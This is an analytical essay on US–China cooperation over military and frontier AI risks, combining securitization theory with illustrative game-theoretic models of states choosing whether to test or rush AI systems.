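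Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe everything Chinese officials tell them. If the officials say they are testing for a danger, their answers to detailed questions will show whether they understand it and have worked on it. Good answers would give the Americans confidence in China's competence, if not its intentions. Sheehan rejects trading chips for safety measures, because he thinks a government that took precautions only as a concession would carry them out badly. He would walk away if China wanted only that trade.

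*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) adopts Sheehan's framework and proposes regular meetings between technical experts from both governments. They would discuss cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable software that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. They would also compare tests and remedies, and perhaps promise to contact each other about urgent events between meetings. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models.

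Advocates of acting in parallel cite Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement as a precedent. They read it as two separate policies announced at the same time. Each government already thought that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The negotiators settled when and where to announce the policies but did not bargain over whether to follow them.

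This explains how the two countries could issue the statement without any means of checking it. It also makes the statement a weaker example of cooperation, since neither side gave anything up. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) treats the statement as evidence that limited agreements are possible. Both readings can be partly right, because a public promise may be easy to make but embarrassing to abandon, particularly for a leader who might later be tempted to make an automated threat.

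Acting in parallel suits civilian AI better than weapons. Sheehan's examples are mostly commercial models, whose developers already publish some of their safety research, while militaries have strong reasons to keep their tests secret. Some military dangers also need a joint rule. A navy can test its own patrol drone for years without learning how a foreign warship will interpret the drone's sudden turn. And if a government decides that automation would help it win a crisis, self-interest will push it to accept the danger. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that the two countries may then have to adapt quickly.

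### What would count as success

McGuire is more cautious in his own article than in MacCarthy and Schonander's account, which presents him as wanting the dialogue to produce limits on both countries' AI. He did not want Trump to seek an agreement at the May 2026 summit. He wanted a dialogue confined to safety, together with much tighter export controls that would widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He argued that China might then accept limits on its AI in return for modest limits on American AI, and comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. He would consider an agreement of that kind, some years from now, a success.

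McGuire's own evidence suggests a weakness in his plan. If Chinese strategists believe that the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions, a wider gap could make them less willing to negotiate. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and thinks this is the stronger parallel for AI. McGuire's other route to cooperation is an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks is too dangerous to wait for. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive before that crisis but signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within a year of it.

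Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, wants something sooner. He thinks the governments could define red lines for AI in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation, and set up a mechanism for managing crises. Officials would then know which acts the other side considered intolerable and whom to contact after one occurred. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander judged this too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Two months later the governments agreed to set up the incident channel, so Triolo's hope for a crisis mechanism, at least, was more realistic than MacCarthy and Schonander thought.

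MacCarthy and Schonander would be satisfied with a common understanding of a short list of risks and the technical ways to reduce them. They do not want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Sheehan would look for safer AI in both countries and a better understanding in each government of what the other is doing. These goals are easier to reach than McGuire's or Triolo's, but it is harder to tell when talks have failed to meet them, so diplomats could be satisfied with years of meetings that make no AI system safer.

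### Where the three camps disagree

The advocates of a common interest, the sceptics and the supporters of parallel action have different ideas about incentives, so they would predict different responses from a military whose rival dropped a safety precaution. Sheehan would expect a sensible government to keep its own precaution. Horowitz and Scharre would fear a race to the bottom. A sceptic would add that a government may never have wanted the precaution if speed or a frightening threat offered an advantage.

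They also differ on how each government sees the danger. McGuire thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling behind the United States, and much less about terrorists with dangerous AI. The ChinaFile contributor thinks China has become more attentive to AI risks as the technology has advanced. Both could be true, and Beijing's stronger fear in a crisis may not be the one its diplomats mention.

Xiao and Qi hope that quick contact over a hotline would help a government tell an accident from an attack. Sceptics can reply that a government that had attacked deliberately would also use the hotline to claim it was an accident. Parallel action helps only indirectly, by giving officials a better idea beforehand of how the other side's systems fail.

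They also disagree about sharing technology. McGuire argues that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, and that the same should apply to advanced AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. On the other side, MacCarthy points out in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the superpowers did work together on ways to verify arms control, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. The two precedents are compatible because working together on verification is different from helping a rival build weapons, though that distinction is less clear with AI.

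The unanswered calls during the balloon crisis support those who doubt that channels would work when needed. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Asia Society finds that the gap Xiao saw between expertise and authority also exists in the agencies of both governments. A hotline could therefore connect two officials who are willing to talk but unable to explain what happened.

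Finally, they disagree about whether describing AI as a competition does harm. The AI company Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a secure American lead would make AI safer, because companies and governments in a close race would cut corners. According to Domino Theory, Triolo answered that describing China's progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make safety talks harder. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* also warns that calling AI a race may increase the dangers both countries want to avoid. McGuire thinks the rivalry is real whatever people call it, and that politer language would not change China's interests. Sheehan's approach could work either way, because it asks governments to be careful out of self-interest.

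## The case that framing itself changes the politics: securitization theory

McGuire's view that politer language would not change China's interests assumes that the rivalry exists whatever people say. But in securitization theory, which the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver and his colleague Barry Buzan developed in Copenhagen, a leader who calls something a matter of national security also claims powers that governments do not have in ordinary politics. If they are right, the race frame and the accident frame could lead to different policies for the same weapons.

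### Security as an act of speech

Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, asked what officials do when they use the word "security", whereas scholars had usually asked how dangerous a threat was and how to defend against it. He compared using the word with betting, making a promise or naming a ship, because in each case saying the words performs the act. An official who names a security problem claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on this during the Cold War, tying public order to the survival of the state so they could respond to a call for reform as if it were an attack.

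Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a general framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They still reserved the word "security" for matters of survival, but they looked for claims about threats to survival in five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. To securitize an issue, in their sense, is to win acceptance of it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

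Morsut and Engen (2023) summarise how securitization works in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*. Someone with authority, usually in government, says that a threat endangers something that must survive, such as a state, a society or an ecosystem. The speaker proposes measures that go beyond normal politics, and an audience accepts the claim. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only tried to securitize the issue. Stritzel (2007) cites Buzan and Wæver's definition of securitization as a successful speech act that creates a shared understanding. Depending on the measure, the audience might be a parliament that must approve the money, a public that must tolerate secrecy or officials who must carry out the orders.

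Wæver accepts that some threats are real and need a military response, such as a foreign army crossing the border. But he argues that treating a danger as a security problem is a choice, and that this choice strengthens whoever is in charge. It also puts them at risk, because a leader who says the state's survival is at stake may lose everything if the claim fails. Wæver thinks this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989, when the ruling parties had stopped believing in themselves and nobody at the top was willing to call for order.

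### An American case for winning the race

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to build superintelligence before China. He said the survival of the free world was at stake, because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He identified the Chinese Communist Party as the threat, and expected it to steal American research or overtake it. The exceptional measures he proposed included military-grade secrecy at AI laboratories and a government-led project like the Manhattan Project.

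Aschenbrenner, a private citizen, could only propose these measures, while President Trump had the authority to order them. When Trump introduced his administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. His audience included Congress, the AI companies and allied governments whose firms sell chipmaking equipment.

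That audience has accepted only part of the case. Washington restricts chip sales to China for security reasons and keeps secret the thresholds it uses to judge the hacking abilities of advanced models. But private companies still build the leading American models and sell access to them worldwide. Allies may be harder to persuade. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) notes that American officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether Europeans agree depends partly on whether they trust that warning more than their own good experience with the equipment.

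*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Chinese officials who took the essay for American policy would have a reason to speed up their own programme, and Americans could then cite that programme as proof that the essay was right. But the same events would occur if China had been racing all along and Aschenbrenner had noticed. Telling the two cases apart would require evidence of what Chinese officials planned before they read American claims about a race, which securitization theory cannot supply.

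### Moving an issue out of emergency politics

Wæver wanted "less security, more politics". He and his co-authors call this desecuritization, which means moving an issue back from emergency measures into ordinary bargaining and regulation. They prefer it in the long run because emergency politics leaves little room for debate and encourages people to divide the world into "us" and "them".

Desecuritization is hard to do by announcement, because a president who declared that Chinese AI was no longer a threat would still have people thinking about threats. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, points out that no phrase desecuritizes an issue in the way that the word "security" can securitize it. People have to start discussing the issue in other terms, and accidents offer such terms. For example, two governments can compare notes on faulty sensors without either calling the other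 an enemy.

Wæver's discussion of pollution helps explain why this might work. He describes security as a contest in which one state tries to impose its will on another. Environmental damage can be just as serious, but it is generally unintentional, so it lies outside what he calls the "realm of will". Software faults are also unintentional, but people choose to build an unreliable weapon and send it into a disputed sea, so a government that wants an enemy can still blame its rival for recklessness.

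Hansen identifies four ways issues have left emergency politics. The original model was détente, the easing of the Cold War in Europe, which she calls change through stabilisation. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". If Western governments stopped threatening the communist regimes, those regimes would have fewer excuses for treating contact with the West as an attack. The conflict continued in the background, as it would if the United States and China made their drones safer but still disagreed about Taiwan. This approach can protect bad governments. China worries about what AI could do to Communist Party rule, and reassuring it on that point could mean accepting censorship.

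Sometimes one threat takes the place of another. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran stopped being a security issue while northern Iraq was becoming one. Some theorists think this always happens, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. Xiao's suggestion that Washington and Beijing begin with AI misuse by terrorists and criminals could work the same way, by giving the two governments a common enemy so that they fear each other a little less.

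Rearticulation, the most ambitious form, resolves the dispute that created the fear. Denmark and the German states fought over their border in the nineteenth century. A 1920 referendum and later policies to protect minorities on both sides eventually made the border an ordinary administrative matter. A comparable change between the United States and China would require some settlement over Taiwan, which an agreement on software faults cannot provide.

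Hansen's last form is silencing, in which an issue leaves the security agenda because officials no longer notice the people it affects. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes treated women who had fought as victims or camp followers, and money went to male former fighters, whom officials regarded as a danger to the peace. Describing military AI failures as accidents could have a similar effect. If the Pentagon described the Minab school strike only as a software problem, it would be easier to avoid asking who approved the target and what the victims' families were owed.

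### Risks without an enemy, and threats to everyone

Some writers had argued that governments were using the language of risk to make emergency powers permanent and apply them to dangers that were only hypothetical. Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) instead argues for separating risk from security. A threat directly causes harm, and the usual response is to defend against it, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, and the response is long-term precaution. Corry calls treating an issue as a risk "riskification". His main case is climate change, where there is no enemy to deter but governments can reduce emissions and build flood defences.

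The two approaches raise different questions about military AI. An admiral who sees China's drones as a threat asks how to shoot them down, while one who sees them as a risk asks about crowded sea lanes, untested software and how many seconds a crew has to decide. Riskification can still involve serious restrictions. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they think people accepted because the authorities explained them openly.

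In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended the theory to larger groupings. Their earlier work had concentrated on states and similar groups, which find it easy to portray each other as threats. It is much harder to convince an audience of a threat to all humanity. Between these levels they placed macrosecuritization, in which many states organise their politics around one larger threat. The Cold War is the obvious example, and also a warning, because it united each bloc against the other. A shared fear of AI accidents would support US–China cooperation only if both countries were in the same bloc.

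The political scientist Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023) studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to humanity as a whole. In his dissertation he concluded that success or failure depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. Advocates of the accident frame hope that a common danger will bring the United States and China together, but on Sears's account the two would have to come together first for the world to treat the danger as common. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of his research on the atomic bomb, points to another obstacle. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether the weapons endangered humanity at all, as they do now about AI.

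### One accident, four possible responses

An armed American patrol drone in the South China Sea could mistake a Chinese coastguard ship for an attacking vessel, fire on it and kill four sailors. If the US Navy then publicly traced the error to the drone's software, the consequences would depend heavily on how the two governments chose to describe the incident.

They could return the matter to ordinary regulation. An independent board would publish the cause, as investigators do after an airliner crash. The navy would have to certify its software before using it again, legislators would question the admirals in public, and lawyers would settle compensation. Civilian AI is already moving this way in some places, including California and New York, which have incident-reporting laws. Weapons are much less likely to follow, because China could also learn from the published report how to confuse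 the drone. Max expects safety protocols to advance through commercial channels while governments develop their most sensitive AI in secret.

The two governments could instead treat the collision of their forces as a risk to manage. Both would keep their drones, but they might agree on minimum distances and on delays before a machine may fire, and use the incident channel to explain errors. The United States would still see China as a competitor, but fixing the problem would not depend on deciding whether China was an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, shows that the language of risk already exists alongside talk of adversaries. Speakers who describe AI as a risk call for prevention within existing regulation. However, safer drones may encourage admirals to send out more of them. *The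 Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Stafford and his co-authors, using a 2022 model of technology races, found that spending on safety could raise the overall danger by encouraging earlier deployment.

Declaring a shared emergency would go much further. The two presidents might say that automated weapons threatened the survival of both nations, withdraw them from the region and let foreign inspectors examine the software. Governments seriously discussed measures on this scale after the first atomic bombs, when influential Americans considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly. Sears's findings suggest that such moments rarely last. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies in the name of humanity's survival would protect humanity or merely spread power across the globe. The political danger is that two governments could declare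 a joint emergency and use it to impose rules on countries that had no say in them.

The accident could also intensify the rivalry. Chinese officials might call it proof of American recklessness and build more weapons to protect their ships. American officials might say that if even their careful navy could make such a mistake, it would be too dangerous to let a less careful one take the lead. Both governments would then be using safety as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner made a version of the American argument in 2024, when he called for a lead of years rather than months so that the United States would have time to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. Anthropic's case for a secure American lead is similar.

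The Baruch Plan shows how a rival may interpret such an argument. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international organisation control all dangerous atomic work. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The danger was real and the proposal was radical, but the United States knew how to build a bomb and the Soviet Union did not. A useful test of arguments about accident risk is therefore whether the speaker would accept the same limits on their own weapons.

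These outcomes can occur together. A government might regulate chatbots as ordinary products, manage encounters at sea as a risk and still race to build better targeting software. Because military AI is a security issue from the start, framing it as an accident risk is more likely to change how rivals handle it than to remove it from emergency politics altogether. The theory cannot establish which effect has prevailed, so the evidence must come from the policy record since 2023 and from experiments on public opinion.

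### What "safety" means in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The accident frame also depends on governments meaning roughly the same thing by "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official AI policy documents that the United States, the European Union and China published between 2023 and 2025. The documents included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each government, they drew a network linking terms that appeared together in a sliding 15-word window more often than chance would predict.

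| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | Risk | High-risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms most closely associated with safety | Robustness, reliability | Health, security | Stability, testing |
| Terms at the influential core of the network | Education, employment, finance | Conformity assessment, certification bodies | Generated content, labelling |
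| Guo and Zhang's interpretation | A system to make more reliable | A product to certify | Infrastructure to keep in line with political order |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. American officials use "AI safety" to mean that a system works reliably, while Chinese officials use it to mean that a system does not disturb society. Guo and Zhang think this makes rules harder to coordinate than any clash of interests would suggest, because officials can sincerely agree on a text and then regulate different things at home.

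The Chinese result matters most for the accident frame. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator may use the same word for a faulty sensor and for a threat to the state. An American diplomat who says "safety" to avoid the subject of national security could be heard in Chinese as raising it.

The evidence for the American half of the contrast is thin. The word "safety" appears only 26 times in the American documents, compared with 154 in the European ones, and *anquan* appears 196 times in the Chinese ones. "Robustness" falls within only 15 of the sliding windows in the American texts, as many as a single mention would produce, so one sentence may account for the strongest American association. The documents are also poor evidence about weapons. The AI Act does not cover military systems, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts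 may differ from what officials do.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Competition with the United States has strengthened this message, which draws on old anxieties about technological weakness and on the Party's concern for its own rule. Zeng warns that the strategy could undermine Beijing's aims for AI. Foreign governments that hear Chinese leaders link AI to national survival have another reason to restrict exports to China.

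Zeng's account also makes the theory's idea of an audience more useful outside democracies. Chinese leaders do not need votes to declare an emergency, but they do need mayors to fund laboratories and engineers to work in them. Warnings about accidents would have to persuade such people too. A joint statement with Washington would mean little if provincial officials and arms makers still believed that Beijing would reward them only for speed.

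### Objections to the theory

The theory describes what happens if a leader securitizes AI and an audience agrees, but it offers no way to predict whether either will happen. In early 1989, Wæver wrote that a claim of security might fail, but he did not foresee that the communist governments of Eastern Europe would collapse later that year. Hansen replies on his behalf that politics is unpredictable, so people must choose without guarantees and answer for their choices. Juha Vuori likewise defends a version of the theory that holds people responsible for how they speak about security, while taking account of the circumstances in which they speak. These are good reasons to hold leaders to account for their words, but they are less helpful to a diplomat who has to decide whether the word "accident" will calm Beijing or offend it.

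Another weak point is the theory's account of the audience. Buzan and Wæver make the audience's acceptance decisive, but critics complain that they say little about who belongs to it or how anyone would know that it had agreed. These questions are even harder to answer for military AI, because the people who matter may be a dozen officials and members of a congressional committee meeting behind closed doors, and there may be no speech to study. Hansen notes that the Copenhagen School accepts that some threats become so well established that nobody needs to argue that they are threats any more, but has no method for identifying these cases. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* criticizes the theory more broadly for lacking a coherent method.

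Researchers have responded by studying routines as well as speeches. For military AI, that could mean following budgets, testing rules and decisions about what to classify. If the Pentagon often talked about accidents while cutting the time for testing, the cuts would be better evidence of its priorities than the speeches. Studying routines makes the theory easier to test, but it takes attention away from language, which made the theory distinctive.

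The boundary between ordinary and exceptional politics is also unclear. Chip export controls are drastic for a company that loses its Chinese customers, but officials issue them through a normal regulatory process. The 1998 book partly allows for this by also describing securitization as a more extreme form of ordinary politics. The difference is probably one of degree, so whether AI has been "securitized" will often have no yes-or-no answer.

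A policymaker might worry more that desecuritization is sometimes a mistake. If China were preparing to use AI in an attack on Taiwan, treating its weapons mainly as an accident risk could leave American forces unready. Wæver's warnings about emergency politics do not show that every emergency is false, and Hansen accepts that desecuritization must be justified in each case. For the US Navy, that would mean giving captains a way to explain a drone's mistake to a nearby Chinese ship, without having them assume that any Chinese drone turning towards them is doing so by mistake.

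## When a shared danger leads to cooperation: a worked model

The result could be Sheehan's parallel action or the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre fear, depending on what each government thinks it would gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when each could happen. The game below is an illustration that uses invented numbers, not an estimate of any real danger.

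### The game

Two states have each developed a military AI system. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to test its system fully or rush it into service. A state that rushes while its rival tests gains an advantage worth *a*, and the rival loses *b*, which may be more than *a* if governments fear falling behind more than they value being ahead. Each state that rushes also adds a probability *p* of an AI accident, such as one that starts a fight between them, in which both states would lose *L*. Each rushed system therefore gives both states an expected loss of *pL*. A 5% chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 5.

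The table gives one state's scores, and its rival faces the same choices. It ignores the small chance that both states have an accident.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 0 | −*b* − *pL* |
| State rushes | *a* − *pL* | −2*pL* |

When the rival tests, the state is better off rushing only if *a* is greater than *pL*. When the rival rushes, the state faces the danger from the rival's system whether it tests or rushes, so the only danger that affects its choice is the one it would add. It is then better off rushing if *b* is greater than *pL*.

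With *L* at 100 and *p* at 5%, *pL* is 5. Three sets of stakes then lead to three different games.

| Stakes | Both test | State rushes, rival tests | State tests, rival rushes | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3, *b* = 3 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −10 | Test, whatever the rival does |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 8 | 0 | −2 | −13 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| *a* = 8, *b* = 8 | 0 | 3 | −13 | −10 | Rush, whatever the rival does |

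If *a* and *b* are both 3, each state tests for its own reasons, as Sheehan's parallel action requires, and would do so even if it knew its rival was rushing. Talks might still help the two states test better, but neither needs a promise from the other.

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 8, the states are in an assurance game. Both would like to test, but neither wants to be the only one. Each government should test if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above 60%. Confidence-building measures are useful because they can raise that estimate without changing either government's interests. Greater fear of accidents can also reduce the trust needed. If both governments thought the accident probability was 6% instead of 5%, each would need to be only 40% confident that the other would test.

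If *a* and *b* are both 8, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Trust makes no difference, because even a state that is certain its rival will test gains 3 by rushing. A penalty of more than 3 for rushing would solve the problem. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

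Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish verification, which tells a state whether its rival is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which makes breaking the agreement more costly. Verification can be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs enforcement. No authority can enforce an agreement on both the United States and China, so the two would have to design an agreement under which cheating carried its own penalty. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact of this kind. The state that is ahead shares some of its discoveries, and the state behind agrees not to pursue one type of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges.

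### When belief in the danger is enough

Now suppose both governments in the prisoner's dilemma come to believe that rushing carries a 10% chance of an accident. The expected loss from rushing rises to 10, which is more than either *a* or *b*. A state that rushes alone now scores −2 instead of 3. If its rival rushes, a state scores −18 by testing and −20 by rushing too. Testing is now best for both whatever the other does, so they need no inspectors or penalties.

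The best argument for basing cooperation on accident risk is that governments act on the danger they believe they face, so new evidence about accidents could end the dilemma even if the weapons and the rivalry stayed the same.

Other models also have a threshold of this kind. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always work safely score 59 each. Two that always cut corners each score 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk is below about 13%, both companies do better when both cut corners, so they have no shared reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. In that model, the race goes on forever if the risk is low but cannot if it is high.

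However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If Washington put the probability at 10% and Beijing put it at 5%, Washington would test and Beijing would rush. By their own estimates, Washington would score −18 and Beijing 3. Washington would then have good reason to warn Beijing about the danger of rushed AI. But a government that planned to rush would give the same warning, because it too would do better if its rival tested. So Beijing would learn little from the warning and might suspect a trick, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. Evidence from Beijing's own engineers would probably be more persuasive.

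Governments may also disagree about *a* and *b*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. A leader who wanted the fear that an automated nuclear threat creates, which Schwartz and Horowitz studied, would have a larger *a* than the weapon's performance alone would suggest.

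### Safer technology can make the race more dangerous

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 3, so both states test, and engineers make rushed systems safer, cutting the accident probability from 5% to 2%. Each state's expected loss from its own rushing falls to 2, which is less than it could gain. Both states now rush and end up at −4 instead of 0, and the improvement has raised the chance of an accident from zero to about 4%. If *a* and *b* are both 8, the same improvement helps, because both states were already rushing and their losses fall from 10 to 4.

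In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this effect, known as risk compensation, in a much more detailed model. Two states gradually learn about a new technology, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of it. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between the rivals, so a disaster is always worse than defeat.

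In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available to each state has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well. The race is therefore safest when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous, and most likely to end in disaster when the technology is dangerous but not enough to make either state wait.

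Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is only somewhat behind may gamble on a system it barely understands if that system could still win and the state badly wants to avoid defeat. If the state caught up, it could get the same performance from a safer version. On this model, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead could make China more cautious or more reckless, depending on how useful China's weaker systems were and how much it feared losing.

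In the model, more enmity between rivals never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Reducing enmity is therefore less likely to increase the danger than widening or narrowing the gap between them.

### Accidents that hurt only one side

So far in this model, every accident has cost both states the same. If each state suffered only from its own accidents, their choices would not change, because each already ignored the danger it could not control. With *a* and *b* at 8 and *p* at 5%, both would still rush, and each would score −5 instead of −10. They would still do better if both tested, but only because neither gains an advantage when both rush. Neither would have any reason to care whether the other's systems were safe. When Stafford and colleagues changed their own model in this way, they again found risk compensation and reckless laggards.

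The common interest disappears if one state bears none of the loss. Suppose every accident happened off the Chinese coast, with a loss of 100 for China and none for the United States. At a 10% accident probability, the United States would still gain 8 by rushing alone, and China would score −18. The United States would have no reason to sign an agreement to test, because it would give up its advantage without getting anything in return. The losses from real accidents will usually be partly shared. If AI did contribute to the Minab school strike, Iranian families bore almost all of the direct loss.

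How the dangers from the two states combine also matters. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models two parties deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. The result can be a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or no problem, depending on the size of the risk and whether the two parties' risks add together.

In the game above, the risks from the two states add up, so each state makes the world safer by testing. That is reasonable for drones, since each navy's untested drones bring their own chance of a mistake. But if one state's rushing were enough to create the whole danger, testing would prevent nothing when the rival rushed, and rushing would always be the best reply to rushing. With *a* and *b* at 8 and *p* at 10%, a government would then test only if it were more than 80% confident that its rival would too.

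Other accidents, like the exchange of fire between a patrol drone and a warship, happen only if both states' systems are inadequately tested. Testing by either state would prevent such an accident, so each would prefer that the other do it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the pessimistic assumption furthest. The paper studies a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work people do. The winner takes almost everything, but a failed system ruins everyone, whoever built it. Because the ruin is the same for both sides, it does not affect either side's decision about whether to move first. A worse disaster does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss.

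Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before a race begins, and cooperation is stable if an accident would do enough harm. In Tan's model, the race has already started and each side assumes the other will speed up.

Tan suggests that autonomous weapons may follow the same pattern. That seems doubtful for most weapons now in service, because a lead in drones does not give one country control over the other, and a fault in one navy's drones does not ruin both countries. His result is a stronger warning about attempts to build a single decisive technology than about these weapons.

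### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, but each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster instead of succeeding. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

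In one case of the model, cutting every precaution is worth as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50% for two teams with maximum enmity and 80% for five. For two teams with half that enmity, it is zero.

In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions. If their enmity is halved, the chance rises from zero to 42%.

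Later work gives a more mixed picture. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information can reveal a large gap in capabilities, which makes states compete less, or a small one, which makes them cut safety drastically to win. In their model, a race is usually safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

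These results suggest that the effect of a confidence-building measure depends on what information is shared. A navy that tells a rival how thoroughly it tests its drones gives the rival a reason to test its own, but telling the rival how good the drones are may give it a reason to hurry.

### Turning a dilemma into an assurance game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against every country's interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think describes how supporters of a race see the situation, then change the scores in three steps. They say only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

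| Reason for the change | Neither races | State races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control over AI | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A lead may not bring lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The extra danger in the second row does not change either state's best choice. Racing still gives a state 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. In the third row the winner's prize is smaller, because a rival could steal the leading AI model or sabotage the project. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is never worse. Only the final row is an assurance game.

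That final step is the weakest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score for neither state racing from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation to bring extra benefits, but two states can refrain from racing without cooperating on anything. They also count the added danger only when both states race, although a state that raced alone would be taking risks too. If they had lowered the score for racing alone below 3 to reflect those risks, their matrix would have become an assurance game without any assumption about the benefits of cooperation. Their argument would then depend, as the military AI game does, on how much danger one reckless state creates by itself.

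They add that racing can persuade a rival to race. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to do so.

### Showing that a state is not rushing

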